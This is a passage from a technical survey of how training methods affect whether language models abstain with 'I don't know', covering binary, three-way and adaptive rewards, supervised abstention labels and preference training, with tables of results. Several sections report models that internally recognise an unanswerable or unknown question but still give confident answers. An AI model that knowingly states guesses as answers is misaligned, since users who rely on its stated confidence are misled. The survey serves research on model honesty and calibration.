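| Abstention | 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Each abstention has the same negative advantage as each wrong answer. If the group had no correct answers, every reward would equal the average of 0, so every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the question. In general, an abstention in a group of G responses with k correct answers has an advantage of −k/G before division by the standard deviation. This is never positive, so training never reinforces abstaining, even on a question the model always gets wrong.

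Some of this pressure is useful. In a group with seven correct answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is −0.875, which is reasonable because the model evidently knew the answer. But in a group with one correct answer, six wrong ones and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is still negative, at −0.125, even though an answer has only about a one-in-seven chance of being correct. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each group counts, but not the sign of the advantage.

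Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the average push toward one kind of response over another when the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Applied to answering and abstaining under binary reward, their formula gives

push toward answering = (n − 1) h (1 − h) p,

where n is the group size, h is the probability that the model answers and p is the probability that an answer is correct. With n = 8, h = 0.75 and p = 1/3, as in the example, the push is about 0.44. It is positive whenever p is above 0 and the model sometimes answers and sometimes abstains. It fades as abstentions become rare, because fewer groups then contain both kinds of response.

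### Why abstentions vanish and errors remain

A binary reward gives wrong answers and abstentions the same score, but training on it doesn't reduce them equally. A wrong answer is usually specific to its question, while "I don't know" is the same response to every question. Because the same parameters produce every response, learning to answer one question can make the model more likely to answer others. Training on questions that the model sometimes gets right can therefore make it abstain less on questions that it never gets right.

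Bottman and Oblomkov found this kind of spillover when they trained two models to judge whether short programs were correct. The verdict "correct" always earned a fixed reward, while "buggy" earned a larger one if the model also gave an input on which the program failed. No such input exists for a correct program, so groups for correct programs could only favour the verdict "correct". Yet when the expected reward for trying to expose a bug was three times the fixed reward, the trained models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. Training on the buggy programs must have pushed the models towards saying "buggy".

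Ravikumar describes a broader case from Yin and colleagues (2026). Reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems from GSM8K made models more likely to call software tools that weren't available, although the training involved no tools. The same problem appeared when the researchers merely prompted models to reason, so the reward can't be the only cause.

### Better answers, no abstentions

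*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested binary reward on factual questions by using GRPO to train two models on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches. The table gives percentages before and after training. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions the models didn't train on.

| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 38.7 → 56.3 | 55.3 → 43.7 | 6.0 → 0.0 |
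| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 23.0 → 37.0 | 44.5 → 63.0 | 32.5 → 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BioASQ | 43.2 → 60.7 | 35.0 → 39.3 | 21.8 → 0.0 |

The Llama model's abstention rate fell to zero early in training, while its accuracy kept rising. Both models also stopped abstaining on trivia and multiple-choice science questions, neither of which was in the training data.

The effect on errors depends on how often a model abstained before training and how much its answers improve. The Llama model rarely abstained and improved a lot, so after training it gave fewer wrong answers and scored higher at any error penalty. The Qwen model's selective risk on Natural Questions also fell, from 66% to 63%, but after training it answered every question. Its correct answers rose by 14.0 percentage points and its wrong answers by 18.5. These changes cancel out at an error penalty of about 0.76, and at any larger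 penalty the model scored lower than before training.

When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the reference answers instead of training them with a binary reward, abstention also fell to zero, and accuracy improved less or not at all.

Restoring abstention by reinforcement learning can then be difficult, because training can only strengthen responses that the model still produces. Gao and colleagues trained the Llama model with a binary reward, then added a second stage that rewarded abstaining on questions where no sampled answer was correct. The model never abstained during the second stage, so there was nothing to reinforce, and its final abstention rate was still zero. When half of the questions in the first stage already used the new reward, the final model abstained on 41% of test questions.

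Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. Before training, the two-billion-parameter Granite model abstained on only 0.03% of competition mathematics problems when given the option. After training with a three-way reward that scored an abstention higher than an error, the model's abstention rate was zero, although its accuracy had risen from 46% to 66%.

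### The hallucination tax

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect on unanswerable questions. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Their algorithm, PPO, compares each reward with a predicted reward instead of a group average, but abstaining still gets the same reward as a wrong answer. Each problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

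The trained models abstained less on all three test sets: word problems with missing information, factual questions without an answer, and altered competition problems. On the word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%. One of the competition problems originally asked which number had been erased from a list of consecutive integers starting with 1, given the average of the rest. The altered version doesn't say where the list starts, so it has no unique solution. One trained model assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

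Only the exact words "I don't know" in the final answer counted as abstaining, so a model that explained what was missing without using that phrase was scored as failing to abstain. Part of the drop could therefore reflect a change in wording.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that another model had made unanswerable, for which "I don't know" earned a reward of 1. Responses were still graded only as right or wrong, but abstaining was now the right response to some problems, so training could reinforce it. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after each kind of training.

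| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention on unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Abstention on unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy on AMC 2023 competition problems | 57% | 50% |

The 99% is hard to interpret because every factual question in that test was unanswerable, so a model that declined all factual questions would have scored 100%. The share of unanswerable problems needed in training also depended on the model. With the 10% mixture, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still abstained on only 4% of the unanswerable word problems. It learned to abstain reliably only when unanswerable problems made up at least 30% of the training data.

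This method needs problems known to be unanswerable. It doesn't directly teach a model to abstain on an answerable question it would get wrong, because abstaining there still earns 0.

### Reasoning models

Kirichenko and colleagues used AbstentionBench, their collection of questions, to test whether training a model to reason makes it abstain less. They compared each of two reasoning models with the ordinary chat model it was built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. When the right response was to abstain, the reasoning models did so 24% less on average. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, where reasoning had improved their accuracy.

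These two pairs are indirect evidence about rewards, because both reasoning models learned by imitating reasoning written by other models and had no reinforcement learning of their own. Comparing Tülu 3 before and after reinforcement learning is a more direct test, and abstention fell there too.

Longer reasoning didn't help either. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and less often on another. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

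In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. They compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, including Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4-mini. In the prompt, they warned the models that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was. Overall, the ordinary versions did better at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering the others correctly. The reasoning versions did worse at abstaining. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning training, but they didn't separate the effect of the reward from that of other changes made during that training.

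The models often seem able to recognise when a question can't be answered. In the same study, reasoning models identified missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but kept going. Kirichenko and colleagues also found doubts in the reasoning of models that went on to give a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

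Bottman and Oblomkov found similar evidence with logic problems. They trained models with a reward that favoured claiming that a statement followed from given facts, even when it didn't. One model learned to make this claim almost every time, but a probe fitted before the training could still identify from the model's activations which statements followed. If the same holds for factual questions, a model that has stopped abstaining may still contain information about which of its answers are wrong.

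Prompting can restore some of the lost abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention with a system prompt that described when not to answer. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave models photographs and instructions for a robot, such as to fetch an object that wasn't there. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 withheld action on 16.5% of these instructions by default and on 93.6% with the best prompting method. But all 6,069 instructions called for abstention, so the results don't show whether the model would still carry out reasonable instructions when prompted this way.

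### Rewards learned from human preferences

Many requests have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers often ask people to compare pairs of responses. They can then train a reward model to predict which response people prefer, and use its score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Another method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model to make preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones.

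Raters could prefer "I don't know" to a false answer, but only if they notice that the answer is false. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that assertive wording made raters less likely to notice factual errors. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias in reward models, which favoured responses with high stated confidence regardless of their quality. One of their remedies trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. This reduced calibration error, with performance similar to that of ordinary training.

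Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with versions that had gone through fine-tuning and preference training. They gave each pair about 22,000 factual questions and counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. These confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common in the further-trained models, rising from 50 to 1,768 in Qwen3-8B.

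The same model's confident correct answers also increased, from 1,885 to 5,140. A filter that released only answers above 95% confidence would therefore have had a selective risk of about 3% before the further training and 26% after. Its coverage would have risen from 9% to 31%, so part of the increase in risk comes from releasing more answers. A stricter threshold might reduce the risk, but the ranking of answers had also become worse. Across the models, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.51, which is hardly better than chance.

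These results cover all training after pretraining, so they don't show how much of the change comes from human preferences. Prompt format explains some of the change. But when Huang and colleagues gave three further-trained models the same plain prompts as the base models, the further-trained models still made confident errors 4 to 14 times as often. Huang and colleagues also compared successive versions of one model and found that fine-tuning narrowed the range of likely answers, and preference training then widened the gap between the top answer and the alternatives.

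A model can become more confident without abstaining less. In Tülu 3, for example, preference training mostly raised abstention. A model may learn to decline some recognisable kinds of question while becoming more confident in the answers it still gives.

DPO can keep increasing the gap between a preferred response and a rejected one even when the model has little knowledge to support either. Huang and colleagues limit this gap based on how uncertain the model is. In a Mistral model trained repeatedly on the same preferences, this reduced confident errors by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO, without lowering performance on the reasoning tests they used. About 1,560 confident errors remained, 850 fewer than with ordinary DPO.

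## Can a model be taught to abstain by example?

Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses, so an obvious way to teach abstention is to include examples of it. The hard part is deciding which questions should have them, because nobody has a list of the questions a model can answer correctly. The usual method is to test the model on the training questions, then fine-tune it with "I don't know" or "I am unsure" as the target response for those it fails. Three papers from 2023 and early 2024 established this method, each with its own test for which questions the model can't answer.

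### Three versions of the recipe

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) asked the model each training question once and labeled it certain if the answer matched the reference, and uncertain otherwise. In the main version, every target contained the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" for certain questions and "I am unsure" for uncertain ones. A second version replaced the answers to uncertain questions with phrases such as "It is not known".

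The seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, trained with the second version, answered 44% of the questions in ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and got 86% of those right. With ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers, the model answered every question and got 64% right. Per 100 questions, the abstaining model gave 38 correct and 6 wrong answers, compared with 64 correct and 36 wrong for the other, so it scores higher once the error penalty exceeds about 0.86. The abstaining model also tended to answer the questions that LLaMA was more likely to get right before any fine-tuning. The original LLaMA got 72% of those questions right, compared with 38% of all questions.

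The method did much worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The trained model answered fewer than 10% of the questions and got more than half of those wrong. The original model's accuracy was 27%, hardly better than guessing among four options, so many of the answers labeled "certain" were probably lucky guesses.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama-2-7b-chat. They counted a question as known only if all ten answers were correct, and used one of those answers as the training target. For every other question, the target was a fixed sentence beginning "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". After fine-tuning, the model answered 35% of test questions and got 17% of those wrong. But it abstained on 43% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly all ten times.

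Cheng and colleagues reduced this over-abstention by fine-tuning a model on half the data and using the other half for preference training. Correct answers rose from 29% to 39% of all questions, while abstentions on unknown questions fell from 46% to 39%.

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) also sampled ten answers to each question, from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but counted a question as known if at least one answer was correct. The model was then trained to respond to unknown questions by apologizing for not being able to answer. The trained model abstained on 10% of the questions that the original had answered correctly, and on 48% of those that neither model answered correctly. Training on all ten samples for each question, with every wrong answer replaced by the apology, raised these figures to 16% and 68%.

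### Four correct answers out of ten

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 4 of 10 samples. Yang and colleagues' test would classify the question as known, while Cheng and colleagues' would classify it as unknown. R-Tuning uses a single answer, so the question would have a 40% chance of being classified as certain.

The right label depends on the penalty for an error, which can't be determined from the samples. By Chow's rule, a cut-off of t is optimal for a penalty of t/(1 − t), so a cut-off of 10% is optimal for a penalty of only 0.11. With a penalty of 1, the cut-off is 50%, and the model should abstain on this question because 40% is below that. A cut-off of 100% isn't optimal for any finite penalty.

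Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of the model's true success rate. The table shows how often each test would label a question as known if the samples were independent.

| Probability that each answer is correct | One answer, correct | At least one of ten correct | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 100% | 60% |
| 80% | 80% | 100% | 11% |
| 40% | 40% | 99% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 0% |

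The strictest test labels 40% of the questions in the top row as unknown, although the model almost always gets them right. This probably contributed to the over-abstention that Cheng and colleagues found. When they raised the cut-off, the model gave fewer correct answers and abstained more.

Errors in single labels may matter less when the model treats similar questions alike. Suppose it has a 40% chance of answering each of many similar questions correctly. If it answers each one once, about 40% will be labelled "certain" and 60% "uncertain". A model that learns these proportions and gives the more likely response will abstain on all of them, as if the cut-off were 50%. The same reasoning applies to Yang and colleagues' version with all ten samples, and may explain why that version abstained more than their version with a 10% cut-off.

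Changing the cut-off normally requires retraining the model. To avoid this, Cheng and colleagues combined the data from ten cut-offs and put a matching confidence level in each prompt. A user could then make the same model more or less cautious by changing that level.

### Why the labels mislead

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, trace over-abstention to two conflicts in the training data. First, two questions that the model represents almost identically may have different targets, an answer for one and "I don't know" for the other. Training on both makes it harder for the model to tell known questions from unknown ones.

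Second, fine-tuning changes which questions the model can answer. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct only on questions it already answered correctly and confidently. The probability it gave the correct option rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where that probability had been below 50% before fine-tuning. Labels assigned before training can therefore teach a model to abstain on questions it has since become able to answer.

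To remedy this, they do this trial run first, drop the abstention examples on which the model improves, and keep those of the rest where the model was least certain. This reduced over-abstention in their tests, but it also tends to exclude questions that the model confidently gets wrong. *Purging the Gray Zone* likewise tries to improve the labels by basing them on the model's internal activity as well as its answers.

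Labels are also costly to collect and tied to one checkpoint, the saved version of the model that answered the questions, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made for two other models, it answered only 18% and 9% of questions correctly, compared with 29% using its own labels. However, the other models' labels included many abstention examples, which would make any model more cautious, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using another model's labels.

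Even with correct labels, a model may learn to abstain based on features of the question, such as its subject or format, instead of whether it knows the answer. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) separates these two kinds of information. A model that fails most chemistry questions could learn to abstain on all chemistry questions. It would do well on a test with the same mix of subjects, but it would withhold the chemistry answers it knows and still guess at hard questions in its stronger subjects.

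### Does abstention carry over to new subjects?

R-Tuning provides some evidence that abstention learned from examples carries over to new subjects. On ParaRel subjects absent from training, the original model got 34% of all questions right, but 63% of the questions that the trained seven-billion-parameter model chose to answer. A rule based only on the subjects seen in training couldn't easily produce this difference. Zhang, Diao and colleagues call abstention a "meta-skill" that transfers between tasks.

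Other results are less encouraging. When Cheng and colleagues tested their TriviaQA models on Natural Questions, the best model gave a correct answer or a justified abstention on 72% of questions. But 75% of the questions counted as unknown, so a model that always abstained would have scored 75%. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), fine-tuning on questions about time carried over only partly to general knowledge and reading tests.

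*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models on questions where they could use retrieved documents as well as their own knowledge. Trust-Align 3B, a model fine-tuned to abstain, correctly abstained on 89% of the questions that called for it, up from 36% for the original model it was built from. But it attempted only 44% of the answerable questions. The original model answered 43% of the skipped answerable questions correctly, compared with 49% of all answerable questions, so Trust-Align was only slightly better than random at choosing which ones to skip. The benchmark differs from the tasks Trust-Align was designed for, so these results measure how well the method transfers, not how well it works on familiar tasks.

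Training a model on examples of abstention also doesn't clearly beat simpler methods on familiar questions. In a comparison by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, R-Tuning had an average selective risk of 29%, against 24% for a semantic-entropy filter at the same coverage.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Ordinary fine-tuning data can make a model less likely to abstain. If the examples include correct answers that the model could not have learned in earlier training, they may teach it to produce answers without relying on what it has learned.

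In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S. They collected 170 responses to each question and called a fact unknown if none was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point where accuracy on held-out questions peaked, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. When they continued until the model had memorised the whole set, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. When half the set was unknown facts, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. With a set of only unknown facts, accuracy on the test facts that the original model knew best fell from 96% to 56%.

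The harm also spread to types of question that weren't in the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could lead to more errors about who founded a company. Later work described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) suggests that this happens because learning new facts makes the names in those answers more probable, even in unrelated contexts.

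Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect. They fine-tuned a model on correct answers to all their training questions, including about a quarter that it was unlikely to know. Its accuracy on 1,000 easy questions that the original model had answered perfectly fell to 88%. When the training answers to the unknown questions were apologies instead, accuracy fell only to 96%.

According to *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses it saw for unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. Changing those responses to "I don't know" should therefore change what the model does when it lacks knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues tried this on the half-unknown set. The model then answered 59% of test questions and got 62% of those right. Correct answers fell from 43% to 36% of all questions, and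 wrong answers from 57% to 22%. Long training no longer lowered the model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

Leaving out the unknown facts also prevented most of the harm from long training, though the model then had no examples of abstention. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 used these findings to keep fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining. The main version of R-Tuning instead trains the model on correct answers to questions it has just failed, but it goes through the data only once, so the harm is probably small.

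Training PaLM 2-S on facts it sometimes got right produced an accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. A strict cut-off for what counts as known would turn the first group into examples of abstention, so it may also make the model worse at recalling facts it only sometimes gets right.

### A warm-up before reinforcement learning

Supervised examples can still prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which can't reinforce abstention if the model never abstains. To teach abstention on unanswerable questions, *Abstain-R1* (2026) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of abstention, then used reinforcement learning on Song and colleagues' mathematics problems.

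Jha and colleagues compared two kinds of warm-up for the Granite model. One used R-Tuning's labels, which make "I don't know" the target for every question the model had answered wrong. The other made "I don't know" the target for a random 30% of questions. The table shows the results on competition mathematics.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 54% | 0% |
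| Reinforcement learning alone | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| Random warm-up, then reinforcement learning | 35% | 26% | 39% |
| R-Tuning warm-up, then reinforcement learning | 21% | 34% | 44% |

Both warm-ups made the model abstain, and the random one did better even though its labels contained no information about what the model knew. Jha and colleagues explain this by the model abstaining too often after the R-Tuning warm-up, in about 60% of its responses against about 30% after the random one, which reinforcement learning couldn't correct. On a multiple-choice medical test, the model gave more correct answers after the R-Tuning warm-up, but also more wrong ones. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

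Compared with reinforcement learning alone, the random version of the warm-up prevented 8 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost 31 correct ones, so it is worth using only if the error penalty is above about 3.9. Jha and colleagues suggest including abstentions in a smaller share of the examples, perhaps 10–20%. That might be enough for the model to abstain occasionally, and reinforcement learning could then train it when to do so.

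## Which rewards make abstaining pay?

A three-way reward can make "I don't know" worth more than a guess. It usually gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a value r between them for an abstention. By Chow's rule, abstaining is then better when the probability p of being correct is below (1 + r)/2. This is equivalent to an error penalty of λ = (1 + r)/(1 − r) when a correct answer scores 1 and an abstention scores 0. With r = 0, the simplest choice, the threshold is one half and the penalty is 1.

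This threshold takes effect in group-relative training even if the model has no estimate of p. The earlier group of eight responses had two correct answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, respectively, the average is −0.25. Each abstention is above average, so training makes abstaining more likely, whereas a binary reward made it less likely. An abstention scores above the group average exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones.

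### A threshold of one half

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with this reward to train models on CRAG, a set of factual questions with up to 50 web pages per question. The models were prompted to reason step by step and to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct graded the answers against a reference. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, averaged over CRAG and three other question sets.

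| Model | Before training | Binary reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |

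The three-way reward cut wrong answers by 32 to 49 percentage points. Accuracy rose only for Llama with documents and fell slightly elsewhere. Compared with the binary reward, it produced 6 to 10 points fewer correct answers but also far fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher in all four rows once the error penalty exceeds about 0.3.

The models didn't learn the threshold precisely. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, the trained Llama model without documents got 8% right and 16% wrong, so it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Larger models also gained less. Averaged over the four sets, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 29% to 21%, with almost no change in accuracy.

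The trained 8B model was less cautious on an easier subject. It abstained on only 3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and got 85% right. The same model fine-tuned with R-Tuning's labels instead abstained on 91%.

### Raising and lowering the threshold

Wei and colleagues also tried r = −0.5 and r = 0.5, which move the threshold to 25% and 75%. On CRAG with documents, Llama's correct answers fell from 57.7% at r = −0.5 to 56.6% at r = 0 and 50.5% at r = 0.5, while wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and 15.8%. They concluded that r = 0 was best because it gave the highest share of correct answers minus wrong ones. But that score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, as the reward with r = 0 does. If each wrong answer loses three points, the penalty that r = 0.5 implies, the three models score −23.0, −1.6 and 3.1, and the one trained with r = 0.5 comes first.

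Jha and colleagues varied r from −0.95 to 0.3 across their experiments, equivalent to penalties from 0.03 to 1.86. The table shows results for reinforcement learning alone on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, to which they added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The figures are again percentages correct, wrong and abstained, and some rows don't add up to 100.

| Abstention reward r | Threshold | Qwen-3-4B | Granite-3.3-2B |
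|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 |

Neither model abstained at r = −0.5, which is an optimal policy under that reward for questions with four options. For Qwen, the only clear gain came at r = 0.3. With the matching penalty of 1.86 for each wrong answer, training raised its score from about 15 to about 29 points per 100 questions. At r = 0, the trained model gave fewer correct answers than the original and about as many wrong ones.

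Jha and colleagues conclude that values of r from −0.25 to 0.3 reduce errors on multiple-choice questions without a severe loss of accuracy. But Granite lost two-thirds of its correct answers at r = 0 and stopped answering altogether at 0.3. These changes are too large to be sampling noise, even with such small test sets.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested a much wider range of penalties. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, and they trained a separate model for each penalty λ. They first used Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1 to 10, it got fewer than 2% wrong. It abstained on 60–95% of hard puzzles at these penalties, and at most of them it abstained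 on 5–15% of easy ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on hard competition mathematics. The table shows three of the five resulting models. The last three columns give each model's score at three penalties, in points per 100 questions.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
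| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost 0% | 88.6 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

Each of these models scores highest at the penalty it was trained for. When all five models are compared, this is true at three of the five penalties, and at the other two a model trained with a neighbouring penalty scored slightly higher. A penalty of λ = 1 nearly halved the errors and lost only one correct answer per 100 questions. Raising λ from 1 to 10 prevented between three and four more errors per 100 questions but lost another 25 correct answers, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than about seven times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

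### Asking a cautious model first

Models trained with different values of λ can be used in sequence. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each question to the λ = 10 model first. If it abstained, they passed the question to the λ = 5 model, and so on down to λ = 0, and they returned the first answer they got. On the mathematics problems, this cascade got 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong, with an average of 1.6 queries per question. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the λ = 0 model got 91.1% right but used ten times as many queries.

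However, querying a single model once does nearly as well. If the cascade stops before the λ = 0 model, it gets 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong. The λ = 1 model alone gets 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong, so the three additional models add about 0.9 correct answers and 0.6 wrong answers per 100 questions.

Asking the same model again can also turn an abstention into an answer, because each attempt may follow different reasoning. On the logic puzzles, allowing the λ = 1 model up to 64 attempts raised its correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5% and cut abstentions from 19.5% to 0.5%. About four-fifths of the abstentions that became answers were correct. At a penalty of 1, abstaining on those puzzles was too cautious, at least for a system that can retry.

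### One model for several stakes

Training a separate model for each penalty takes a lot of compute, so it would be more practical to state the penalty in the prompt and have a single model adjust. Instructions alone seem unreliable, however. Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven leading models of 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and kept making errors at all four penalties. But some models do respond to scoring instructions, as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA.

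The penalty can also vary from prompt to prompt during training. Mohamadi and colleagues drew the penalty λ at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 for each mathematics problem, stated it in the prompt and used it in the reward. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the changing penalty acted partly as noise in the reward instead of teaching the model what the number in the prompt meant.

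A prompt can also state the threshold directly. Pan and colleagues describe a method by Wu and colleagues (2026) in which the user gives a value t between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns r = 2t − 1. Abstaining therefore earns 0.8 when t = 0.9 and −0.8 when t = 0.1. Putting r into the formula (1 + r)/2 gives a threshold of t, so the incentive is right at every t. That may not be enough, given the weak response to λ in the mathematics experiment.

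The prompt's instructions should match the reward. Jha and colleagues told their models to answer only if certain, but the rewards in the table made answering worthwhile at confidence thresholds of 25% to 65%, so a model that followed the instruction literally would have lost points by abstaining too often.

### Rewards that adapt to the question

A fixed reward gives an abstention the same value whether the model nearly always answers the question correctly or never does. Three methods adjust that value using the other responses in the group.

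TIAR, the method of Pan and colleagues, starts with fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If p̂ is the share of correct answers among the attempts in the group, attempting the question earns 2p̂ − 1 on average. They argue that abstaining should earn the opposite amount, 1 − 2p̂. On a question the model always gets wrong, abstaining then earns 1, as much as a correct answer.

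Using this value as the reward also changes the group's average and standard deviation, which weakens the signal for correct answers on hard questions. TIAR therefore computes the usual advantages from the fixed rewards and adds the adjustment only to the abstentions:

new advantage of an abstention = old advantage + k(1 − 2p̂).

Pan and colleagues set the strength k to 1.

KARL, from Gao and colleagues, sets the reward according to whether the group of responses contains any correct answer. If it does, a correct answer earns 1 and everything else, including an abstention, earns −1. If it doesn't, an abstention earns 1 and a wrong answer −1. The check uses fresh responses, so it reflects changes in the model's knowledge during training. Wei and colleagues had earlier labelled questions as unknown before training, by checking 256 responses to each, but adding these labels to the three-way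 reward made the results slightly worse.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, compare correct answers only with wrong ones and set the advantage of an abstention separately. If P_r, P_w and P_u are the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the group, then

advantage of an abstention = γ × advantage of a correct answer

γ = (1 − P_u) P_w/(P_u + P_w) − w P_u P_r/(P_r + P_w).

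The first term rewards abstaining when errors are common and abstentions are rare, while the second discourages it when abstentions are common and most attempts succeed. The constant w, normally 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

In the group with two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, p̂ is 1/3, so TIAR adds 1/3 to the advantage of each abstention. KARL gives each abstention −1 because the group contains a correct answer. In UCPO, γ is 0.5 − 0.083, or about 0.42, and a correct answer has an advantage of 1.41, so each abstention gets 0.59. The table compares these results, after division by the standard deviation, with those of fixed penalties. Its last two columns give the advantage of an abstention in an easier group (five correct answers, one wrong answer and two abstentions) and a harder one (six wrong answers and two abstentions).

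| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstention | Abstention, easier group | Abstention, harder group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, λ = 1 | 1.51 | −0.90 | 0.30 | −0.71 | 1.73 |
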